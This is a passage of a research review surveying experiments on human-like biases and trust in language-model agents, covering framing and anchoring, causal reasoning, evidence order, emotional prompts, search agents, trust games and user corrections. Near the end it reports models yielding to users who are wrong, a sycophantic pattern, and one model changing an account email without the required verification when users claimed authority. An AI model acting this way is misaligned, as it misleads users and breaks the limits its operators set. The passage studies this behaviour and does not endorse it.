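Malberg and colleagues also compared models by the absolute value of their scores, and found no clear link with model size or general capability. This measure mixes bias with noise. A program that chose answers at random had an average score close to zero, because its positive and negative scores cancelled out, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any model. A model could therefore score as less biased on this measure just by answering more consistently.

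### More detailed prompts

Knipper and colleagues collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases, and asked each question at five levels of detail. Level 1 was little more than the question. Level 2 added some context and a clear request, level 3 listed the steps to take, level 4 described a good answer, and level 5 added true background information. The table shows the average share of answers that fit each bias.

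| Bias | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 27.8% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 13.4% |
| Anchoring | 38.9% | 35.1% | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| Framing | 52.7% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Representativeness | 55.8% | 60.4% | 49.8% | 51.5% |
| Overattribution | 33.3% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 46.1% |

Adding detail to the questions halved availability bias, which means judging an event as likely because an example comes easily to mind, such as a friend's story about an emergency landing. The added detail barely affected anchoring, and it made overattribution, which means blaming someone's character instead of their circumstances, more common. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the added context drew attention to the part of the question that causes the bias.

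The more detailed prompts, at levels 3 and 4, often also told the model to be objective, accurate or fair, so a fall in biased answers may show only that the models followed this instruction. People might also do better if told to be objective, but no people answered these prompts. The rise in overattribution is more informative, because the models became more biased despite the instruction.

Knipper and colleagues found that larger models gave fewer biased answers, but Malberg and colleagues found that size made no clear difference. Differences in scoring may explain much of this apparent contradiction. A weak model that guesses will often count as biased under Knipper and colleagues' scoring. In the pairs Malberg and colleagues used, guesses cancel out in the average score, though not in the absolute score. The mix of biases also matters, since Bini and colleagues found that larger models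 were more rational in their beliefs but not in their preferences.

Reasoning reduced bias most on framing questions. Qwen2.5-32B gave the biased answer 40% of the time, compared with 18% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size. But these questions put both descriptions in one prompt, such as one surgeon's mortality rate and another's success rate, so a model can convert one figure and compare the two. In the usual disease problem, an agent sees only one description, so it can't calculate that a different wording would have changed its choice.

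### Abstract names and irrelevant sentences

Some biases concern how people reason about causes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on questions about two independent causes of one effect. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet and you learn that it rained, you should think it less likely that the sprinkler was on. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people usually do too little of it. Dettki and colleagues measured it as

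EA = P(cause 1 | effect, no cause 2) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2)

People's explaining-away (EA) score was about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. People also tended to judge one cause more likely when the other was present, even though the instructions said the causes were independent and the question did not mention whether the effect had occurred. Most models avoided this error.

Dettki and colleagues then varied the prompt in three ways. They replaced meaningful names, such as "interest rates", with random strings, inserted irrelevant sentences, and either asked for a number straight away or told the model to reason step by step first. Combining these changes gave eight conditions.

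Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way in all eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, varied considerably when it answered immediately but much less when it wrote out its reasoning. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced explaining away in many models, and written reasoning largely restored it. The added sentences also increased errors about independent causes, although the models still made fewer of these errors than people did.

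When a prompt contains irrelevant text, a model that stops explaining away looks more human on this measure, but only because the text distracts it. The stable models kept reasoning in a way that differs from people's, which fits the view that models have tendencies of their own. However, Dettki and colleagues had no human answers for the abstract or overloaded prompts, so we do not know whether people would have been equally stable.

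It is also unclear how much of people's weak explaining away is a mistake. Dettki and colleagues described each person or model with a formula for the probability of the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^c₁ (1 − m₂)^c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If both causes always produce the effect and nothing else can (m₁ = m₂ = 1, b = 0), the correct EA is 0.5. If m₁, m₂ and b are all 0.5, the correct EA is 0.06. The questions did not give these values, and people allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models did. People's low EA may therefore be partly a reasonable response to missing information. This does not justify their error about independent causes.

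### The order of evidence in a criminal case

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) has human answers to the same changes, which most of these studies lack. It uses six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with one section of evidence suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. In an earlier experiment, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training had rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. They gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, although the evidence was the same.

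Bessis and colleagues gave English translations of the cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, reversing the order in half the trials. In some trials, the model also had to give a rating after the first section. GPT-4o's final ratings clearly depended on the order. An early rating also affected its final one, though not in the same way as in people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects.

Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove the effects. Sensitivity to the order of evidence therefore persisted across several prompts and from one model to a much later one, although it shrank. This is better evidence that models share a human sensitivity than most results on framing or anchoring, because people had judged the same cases in both orders. However, the match was only partial, because the early rating affected people and the models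 differently.

The experiment also used only six cases. The cases were probably not famous, but many psychology papers report that jurors give more weight to late evidence, so the experiment cannot rule out that a model learned the pattern from those papers.

### Emotional stories and assigned emotions

Emotional text can change people's decisions even when it contains no relevant facts. Its effect on models seems to depend heavily on the task. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models on loan applications, grade appeals and emergency triage, each with explicit rules. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, which requires a score of 680. One version of the prompt adds a vivid story about losing a home and being in danger. Another adds a passage of about the same length on a neutral subject, such as a botanical garden.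 A third raises the credit score to 700, which changes the correct decision.

The emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passages (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). More intense stories had no greater effect. The result also held when Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore such stories.

The reported effect is 0.003 on a standard scale, Cohen's h, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in research on people. An effect of 0.3 corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 65%, and one of 0.8 to a rise from 50% to about 86%. But the human figures come from other tasks, such as trials in which jurors had to disregard inadmissible evidence. A sad story might not sway a human loan officer either if the decision only required comparing 672 with 680.

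The version with new facts shows whether the models could change their decisions at all. They made the correct new decision 82% of the time overall, and at least 97% of the time in the financial and medical cases where Chun and Elkins checked this, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two of the grade appeals. The models' indifference to an emotional story means less in those two appeals, because they often ignored relevant evidence as well.

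Models can be far more responsive when the prompt assigns the emotion to them. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble. With reasoning switched on and no emotion in the prompt, Qwen3-4B nearly always picked the option with the higher average payoff. When told to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to feel anger, it gambled even if the average payoff was lower than the sure amount.

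Fear and anger shift people's choices in the same directions as the model's, but less extremely. The model was most likely role-playing. In one example from Tak and colleagues, it works out that the gamble is better, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. Assigned sadness made the model avoid unknown odds slightly more, whereas sadness makes people avoid them less. Tak and colleagues also added a pattern associated with fear directly to the model's internal activity. This made the model more cautious while leaving it sensitive to the odds, which is closer to human behaviour, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

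In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a less direct method. They had models imagine an emotional scene without naming the emotion and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game with four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 and make money. Players have to discover this over 100 rounds.

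On average, the emotional scenes had no significant effect on how well the agents learned. Anger affected some agents, but not always in the same direction. With the simplest agent design, Qwen2.5-7B settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene, while GPT-oss-20b settled later. Neither change reliably led to better or worse choices afterwards.

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety GPT-4 reported on a questionnaire, and that mindfulness exercises lowered it again, though not to the starting level. As with trust, an agent's reports about itself may predict its behavior poorly, so the reported anxiety may have no effect on its decisions.

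Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. A rule determined the answer in the loan cases, whereas the prompt set no rule in the gambles. The emotion also belonged to the applicant in the loan cases, but the prompt assigned it to the model in the gambles. In the card game, the agents could choose any deck and their average results barely changed, which suggests that freedom of choice alone is not enough to produce a large effect.

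Researchers could separate the two explanations by presenting the same emotional passage as either the applicant's story or the model's own feeling, each with and without a binding rule. Each of these four conditions would also need a neutral passage of the same length for comparison. If the effect appeared only when the emotion was the model's own, the model would be role-playing. If it also appeared when an applicant told the story and no rule settled the case, the model would be more like the loan officers and jurors who respond to hardship.

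### Search results that begin with the wrong answer

In most of these experiments, the prompt contains all the evidence. Many agents have to find evidence themselves, so a bias could affect what they look for as well as how they judge it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied both effects in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Z.AI and MiniMax.

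Xiao and Yu generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents. Because the names and events were invented, the models could not know the answers from training. An agent could search by keyword and open documents, up to a fixed number of actions. Xiao and Yu kept the question and the documents the same and changed the order of the search results, the record of earlier work or the user's suggestion. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

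| Model | Wrong document first: more wrong answers | Dead-end history: less switching | Wrong suggestion: lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | not detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | not detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | not detected |
| Claude Fable 5 | uncertain | not tested | excluded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
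| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | not detected | 21.5 |

Xiao and Yu modelled their test of order on anchoring. In one world, the question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results contained a document that correctly named Ines Ashdown, one that wrongly named Maren Morrow, and an irrelevant one. They swapped the two documents that named a director and left the rest of the page unchanged. Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine models, by 7.6 to 66 points. Claude Fable 5 gave too many empty responses for a reliable estimate.

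Models went wrong at different stages. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but gave it in 43% of the other trials. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. An instruction to read more might help Opus, but it would help MiniMax little.

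When Xiao and Yu supplied all the relevant evidence at once, order had a detectable effect in only one model, Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. They suggest that agents are more sensitive to order when they have to search, but caution that the two tasks also differ in other ways. The balance of evidence could explain much of the result. The full evidence contained three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one, so a model could follow the majority. The searching agents had only three actions, so an agent that searched once and opened both documents about the director had one source for each name and no actions left.

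Choosing the first name in a tie is arbitrary, but it does not contradict the evidence. Some models that saw all the evidence also gave so few wrong answers that order could make little difference. GLM-5 gave none in either order, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave at most two in 200 trials. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same balance of evidence, for example by supplying only the two conflicting documents to the models that do not search.

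The order effect had the same direction in every version of the search tool that Xiao and Yu tried, but its size varied. For Opus 5, it ranged from 7 to 36 points, depending on how the tool limited the number of actions and filled the first page. A company that measures the effect with one tool therefore cannot assume it will be the same size in another.

### Dead ends and other people's work

People often continue with a failing plan because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. Xiao and Yu looked for something similar by giving agents a record of ten earlier searches that led nowhere. They then checked whether the agent switched to a productive line of search. A long record might distract an agent whatever it contains, so they also used an equally long record of searches unrelated to any line of inquiry. This splits the total effect into two parts:

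p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The terms p₀, p_N and p_D are the shares of agents that switched after no record, a neutral record and a dead-end record, respectively. For Qwen3-Next, these were 100%, 87% and 23.5%. Having any long record therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point fall, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. In seven other models, the neutral record had no effect, and the dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 always switched.

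The human effect is tied to personal responsibility, since people stick more firmly to a failing course that they chose themselves. Xiao and Yu described the same searches to some agents as their own work and to others as a previous assistant's notes. They detected no difference in switching in any model. For Qwen3-Next, which was by far the most affected by dead ends, the estimate was in the opposite direction from the human effect, with 8 points less switching after someone else's work.

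These agents may have persisted simply because the record suggested what to do next. The prompt told the agent to continue "from where you left off", and after a dead-end record that could mean following the same trail. The neutral record contained the same instruction but no trail to follow. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the agent to start afresh and checking whether the effect disappears. The agents apparently did not persist out of commitment to their own decisions, and the earlier searches had used none of their 12 allowed actions.

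### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Xiao and Yu's third test was for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The user named a wrong candidate and added, "but I'm not sure — can you check?" Each world had three documents supporting that candidate and three supporting the correct one. The latter three were more reliable because they were first-hand records from the time.

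The suggestion lowered accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol lost more than 40 points, mainly because their search results included documents that contradicted the user much less often. Qwen3-Next often had such documents in its results but did not open them. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them and still gave more wrong answers than before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, although all three were sensitive to the order of results. An agent that resists one kind of bias may therefore be susceptible to another, even in the same sort of task.

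The loss in the two GPT models may come partly from the search tool. When the user suggested a name, 79% of Luna's queries contained it, compared with 14% without the suggestion. Searching for a name is a natural way to check it, but a keyword search returns documents that contain that name. A search engine that matched meanings might have returned more of the opposing evidence for the same question.

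The models may also have been trusting the user or agreeing with them, which would be sycophancy rather than confirmation bias. To test this, Xiao and Yu asked some agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This had smaller and less consistent effects, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether it matters who proposed the hypothesis. The people in these worlds are fictional, so before searching an agent could not have come up with the misleading candidate the user had named.

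In further trials with a wrong suggestion, Xiao and Yu told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 40 points for Sol, 30 for Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 opened only slightly more documents that opposed its hypothesis, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. MiniMax M2.5 opened such documents 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Sonnet 4.6, which the suggestion had not misled, barely changed.

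### An experiment that could settle the question

These studies show that many bias-like effects persist across new scenarios, several prompts and different models. We still don't know whether the effects change under the same conditions as they would in people. Few of the researchers tested people under the same changes, and none of those who did also used rewordings that reverse the meaning. An experiment that did both could distinguish between the three views.

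Framing and anchoring are good candidates for testing, since nearly every model that Malberg and colleagues tested showed them. For each bias, researchers would write about 20 new, unpublished versions of the experiment, each with both experimental conditions. Some versions would be controls, including full paraphrases. Others would change the meaning, for example by stating that the anchor was drawn at random. The rest would add a history, an emotional passage or a search for evidence.

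People would have to answer every version too. With 150 people in each condition, the margin of error on a bias effect like the one in the disease problem is about 10 percentage points. If each person answered one question, 20 versions in two conditions would require 6,000 people. The researchers could then compare the bias effects of agents and people across the versions by fitting a line:

E_agent(p) = α + β × E_people(p)

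If the resemblance is real, α should be close to 0 and β close to 1, and most versions should fall near the line. An agent with a fixed tendency would have a β near 0, because its bias effect would stay the same when people's changed. For example, suppose people's effect is 50 points in the original wording, 45 in a paraphrase and 0 when one programme is plainly better. An agent whose effect is 50 points in all three matches people on the original but has a β of 0.

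An imitating agent would be close to the line on versions that resemble published experiments and far from it on the others, especially where changing a few words reverses the meaning. The researchers should therefore rate each version's similarity to published experiments before seeing any answers. They should also repeat the experiment with later models and keep some versions secret until then, so the new models cannot have learned the results from the first round.

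## Whether trust persists when framing, partner or history changes

Many agents send a stranger about as much money as people do in a trust game, but the amount alone does not show why. Researchers can learn more by varying the agent's goal, its partner or the history it sees, and measuring how the amount changes.

### The effect of an assigned goal

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had six models play as the first player for ten rounds. The partner was a program that always returned none, half or all of the tripled money. Each round's prompt stated how many rounds remained, that the partner was the same as before, and how much each side had sent on average. It also described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant.

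Li and colleagues give exact figures only for earnings, but the amounts sent can be calculated from them. If the partner returns half of the tripled money, a player who sends s dollars ends the round with (10 − s) + 1.5s = 10 + 0.5s, which is at most $15. With the profit-maximising prompt, DeepSeek-R1 earned 90% of that maximum, or $13.50 a round, so it must have sent $7 on average. The table shows the average amounts sent by five of the models, calculated this way and accurate to about $0.15.

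| Model | Profit-maximising, partner returns nothing | Profit-maximising, partner returns half | Helpful, partner returns nothing | Helpful, partner returns half | Risk-seeking, partner returns nothing | Risk-seeking, partner returns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $2.6 | $4.9 | $3.6 | $4.9 | $5.3 | $6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.6 | $4.9 | $1.0 | $5.5 | $4.0 | $8.5 |
| o1-mini | $0 | $0 | $0.4 | $6.7 | $8.7 | $9.4 |
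| o3-mini | $0 | $0 | $0.8 | $9.4 | $10 | $10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.7 | $7.0 | $0.8 | $9.1 | $4.3 | $9.7 |

Li and colleagues describe a "collapse" of trust in o1-mini and o3-mini, the two newest OpenAI models in the experiment. When told to maximise profit, both sent nothing to a partner who would have returned $1.50 for every dollar they sent. But when told to be helpful, they sent that partner more than GPT-4o-mini did, so the collapse depended on the assigned goal. Reasoning alone cannot explain it, because DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model and did not show the same collapse.

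Li and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI models could not think ahead. Under the helpful prompt, however, o3-mini sent an average of $9.4 to the partner who returned half and only $0.8 to the one who returned nothing. Sending $8 once and then nothing for nine rounds would produce the $0.8 average, so o3-mini evidently learned from its partner's behaviour. Under the profit-maximising prompt it sent nothing, so no money came back and it had nothing to learn from. In one later round, o3-mini cited the record of zero transfers and zero returns as a reason to keep sending nothing.

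The instructions may have contributed. They first said the model was randomly matched with a person it would not knowingly meet, and only later that it would play every round with the same receiver. One OpenAI model called the game "one-shot", and DeepSeek-R1 wrote that each round might bring a new partner. No people played under these instructions, so we do not know how much being told to maximise profit would reduce the amounts people send.

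### Repayment in single and repeated games

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, now called Gemini) with 82 women from an earlier experiment. The human results cover both a single round and six rounds with the same partner. Both players started with 12 points, and the first could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. The chatbots had no persona in the games shown here, and the figures for the six-round game come from its first round.

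| | People | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, single round | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Returned, single round | 17% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| Sent, six rounds | over 60% | about 50% | over 60% | about 50% |
| Returned, six rounds | 34% | 51% | 21% | 17% |

The chatbots' opening moves matched people's average in the single round, but their repayments did not. The returned shares are percentages of everything the second player holds, including the original 12 points. If the first player sends 8 points, the second holds 12 + 24 = 36 points. The first player then gets back about 6 points at people's average rate, a loss of 2, and between 11 and 12 at ChatGPT-4's rate, a gain of 3 to 4.

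People sent more and returned twice as much when they expected to play the same partner again, whereas ChatGPT-4 and Bard opened with about the same amount either way. When a partner returned 10 percentage points more, people sent about 14 points more in the next round. Claude sent about 2 points less, and ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly reacted.

This last comparison is unfair to the chatbots because Ou and colleagues asked each one to play both sides, and to play five six-round games per request. This task is closer to writing a plausible record of several games than to responding to another player's move. Models can respond when someone else makes the moves, as o3-mini did under the helpful prompt and as the largest Qwen model in Teo's study did when told how much the rest of its group had contributed. Ou and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about opening moves and repayments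 than about how chatbots adapt to a partner.

Personas have a clearer effect. Ou and colleagues classed people as selfish if they had given away less than a tenth of their money in a separate dictator game, and as unselfish if they had given at least three-tenths. In the single-round trust game, the selfish people sent about 49% and the unselfish people about 66%. When told to play a selfish or an unselfish person, Bard sent nearly the same shares as these groups. ChatGPT-4 sent 23% and 73%, and Claude 20% and 87%, so the persona affected these two models three to four times as much as the trait affected people. This may be partly because an instruction to act selfishly has a stronger influence than having been stingy once in another game.

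### How much of the past an agent sees

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from 0 to 80. Two copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. Both were prompted to maximise their long-run payoff and to reason in writing before each move.

In this version of the trust game, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, instead of choosing an amount. They get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. One player can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperating partner, who then gets nothing. The other player does better by cooperating only if the partner cooperates too, so that player's choice still involves trust.

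The table shows the average payoff per round and the share of cooperative moves for two models.

| Past rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, payoff | 4.45 | 9.35 | 9.99 | 8.10 | 5.47 | 4.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, cooperation | 3% | 83% | 99% | 58% | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, payoff | 4.72 | 10.00 | 9.96 | 9.77 | 10.02 | 10.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, cooperation | 5% | 100% | 94% | 90% | 99% | 98% |

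A little history made both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen cooperate, but more history destroyed cooperation in GPT-OSS-120B only. Liu and colleagues count 18 of 28 combinations of model and game as showing this "memory curse". Some of these effects are small. In the trust game, for example, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell from 38% with two visible rounds to 35% with 80.

The researchers think cooperation fell because a long record kept old defections visible, and reading about them made the models think less about future cooperation. As the record grew, the models' written reasoning contained fewer words about cooperation but about as many about risk and betrayal. To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, which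 is strong evidence that length alone was not the cause.

The evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation is weaker. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from another game, and its cooperation in the trust game with 80 visible rounds rose from 35% to 100%. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. Removing the written reasoning had mixed effects. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it did not, while GPT-OSS-120B almost never cooperated either way.

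One result suggests that the wording of the prompt matters as well as the record of past rounds. Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B almost never cooperated when they could see no past rounds, but when they could see one, they cooperated essentially every time, even in the first round, when there was no past to show. The prompt stated how many past rounds the agent could see, and this statement may have been enough to change its first move.

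Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people also cooperated less when they had too long a memory. The decline may be human-like, but no people played this game with the same records. Unlike people, who forget old grievances, an agent rereads every visible round word for word.

### Human experts and algorithms

An agent may have to choose between advice from a person and advice from an algorithm. People often avoid algorithms, especially after seeing them make mistakes. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. It uses one experiment on what the models say and another on what they choose.

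In the first, eight models rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated the expert 5 to 31 points higher on average. The models tended to favour the expert most on the same tasks as people did.

In the second, the models saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each model then bet $100 on which would get the next prediction right. The expert and the algorithm were the better predictor equally often, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks. When both predictors were algorithms with arbitrary names, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the labels "expert" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

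Bo and colleagues ran these tests in mid-2024 and repeated them in January 2026 with models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The table shows the chance of betting on the better predictor in a typical task, estimated from their regression results.

| | 2024, expert better | 2024, algorithm better | 2026, expert better | 2026, algorithm better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | 31% | 78% | 93% | 98% |
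| Larger models | 68% | 97% | 96% | over 99% |

The finding that models delegate to algorithms even when these do worse therefore applies mainly to the older models, especially the smaller ones. The newer models may still lean slightly towards algorithms, but the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Unlike the older models, the newer ones also did not resemble people in their trust ratings. The average gap between their ratings of the expert and the algorithm was close to zero, and all six rated the algorithm higher more often than the expert.

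The ratings and bets could differ because only the bets came with a track record. The wording also compared a specialist, such as a cardiologist, with just "an algorithm". The older models' preference for people shrank when Bo and colleagues changed this to an "expert algorithm" and grew when they changed it to an "LLM agent". But missing information cannot explain why the older models bet on an algorithm after seeing that it was right only half the time.

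### Small talk between agents

Different measures of trust also disagree when the partner is another agent. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues paired copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3 and tried to build trust between them in 24 ways. In some, the agents made small talk for three turns or received a ready-made friendly conversation. In others, one agent's prompt described a long or close relationship with its partner.

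The researchers then measured that agent's trust with a questionnaire designed for couples, with investment games for $10, $1,000 or $100,000, and with persuasion attempts in which the partner always used the same argument against the agent's usual answer to a contentious question.

Small talk made agents 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to change their answers to general questions. Its effect on $100,000 investments ranged from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise. Across the 24 methods, the correlation between success at raising investment and success at persuasion was between −0.04 and −0.26. Questionnaire scores for faith in the partner had a correlation of −0.54 with investment in the $1,000 games. A company that checked its agents with a questionnaire or an investment game could therefore miss how easily a friendly agent can talk them out of a correct answer.

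Humour, compliments and offers of help all had about the same effect on persuasion, and the exact content of the small talk also mattered little. This could mean that any conversation makes an agent less likely to stick to its usual answer. Buyl and colleagues used only friendly conversations, so they did not test this against a neutral or unfriendly one of the same length. The correlations compare methods of building trust rather than models, so they do not show whether models that invest more are also easier to persuade.

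People's survey answers also predict their behaviour in trust games poorly, so disagreement between measures does not make agents unlike people. Researchers would need to give people the same small talk and three tests to find out whether their results disagree in the same way.

### What agents expect of a partner

When the experimenter triples the money sent, sending is profitable on average only if partners return more than a third of what they receive. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much models expect partners to return, and applies it to 20 models.

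A model is given five exchanges in which second players received $75 in total and returned some of it, and it predicts what share the next player will return. A program uses the predicted share to generate five new exchanges, and a new prompt shows the model only those. After about 20 repetitions, the starting figures no longer affect the predictions, which reflect what the model assumed before it saw any evidence.

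This works because each prediction mixes evidence with prior expectation:

prediction = (k × r₀ + 75 × r) / (k + 75)

Here r is the share returned in the five exchanges, r₀ is the share the model expected beforehand, and k is the weight of that expectation, measured in dollars of evidence. In a large review of human experiments, second players returned 37% on average, and the spread of their returns corresponds to a k of about 17. If a model with these expectations were shown players returning 60%, it would predict 56%. If it were then shown exchanges with 56% returned, it would predict 52% on average, and with further repetition its predictions would approach 37%.

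GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the human results. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that players would return less than people do. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions fell into two clusters.

The human figures, however, measure what people return, not what they expect others to return. GPT-4.1's match therefore shows that it predicts returns well, but doesn't show that it trusts as people do. The prompt told the model to imagine being a researcher in behavioural economics, so it could have matched the human figures just by knowing the published averages. The spread of the predictions is less reliable than their average, because the method assumes that each answer is a random draw from the model's beliefs. If the model in the example gave its best estimate every time, the average would still be right, but the standard deviation would be about 8 percentage points instead of 11.

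Yan and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with partners that had different personas. Stereotypes about the warmth and competence of such people predicted its expectations well. Buyl and colleagues describe a related experiment by Lerman and Dover, in which models decided on matters such as loan requests from applicants who differed in competence, benevolence and integrity. According to Buyl and colleagues, the models' trust resembled people's.

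### Users who are right and users who are wrong

An agent should trust someone's correction when it is valid and reject it when it is false. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models do this. For each model, they first found questions it consistently answered correctly and others it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disagreed with every answer, so the user was wrong about the first set and right about the second.

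They scored each model with two formulas from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is how often the agent gave way when the user was right, and F is how often it gave way when the user was wrong. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An agent with an H of 80% and an F of 25% has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.1. An agent with an H of 95% and an F of 80% accepts more valid corrections, but its d′ is only 0.8, and its c of −1.2 means that it gives way easily whether the user is right or wrong.

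GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, and gave way to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in at least 96% of cases, whether the user was right or wrong. This difference between models was much larger than the effect of stronger wording, which made only one model more likely to give way and made the GPT-6 models less likely to do so.

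Citing a textbook had more effect. It made five of the seven models more likely to give in to the user, and it made four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. The second result is surprising because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles should have done better with citations than without.

The models may have been less confident about the questions they got wrong, and so more likely to change those answers whoever objected. That would be useful, but it would not require them to judge whether the user was trustworthy. No people took the test, so it measures how well models discriminate but not how human-like they are.

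Whether a model gave way in conversation did not predict whether it would do so when acting. Basta and colleagues had the same models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models, including Llama, never made the change without verification in 960 conversations each. Ministral 3B did so in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed authority. Most models may have resisted because the prompt gave them a rule to follow, much as models ignored emotional stories when judging loan applications under explicit rules.

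Telling agents to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made them change answers less often, whether the user was right or wrong. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced the rate at which Llama gave way to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced Llama's acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%.

### Separating expectation, generosity and habit

Agents' most persistent trust behaviour is sending a stranger a substantial share of their money when the prompt assigns no selfish goal. Even this depends on the game's form, because most models in Liu and colleagues' two-choice version defected when shown no past rounds. Agents' repayments differ from people's and vary between models. Their preferences between partners depend on whether researchers ask for a rating, a bet or a change of mind, and some of these preferences have changed within two years.

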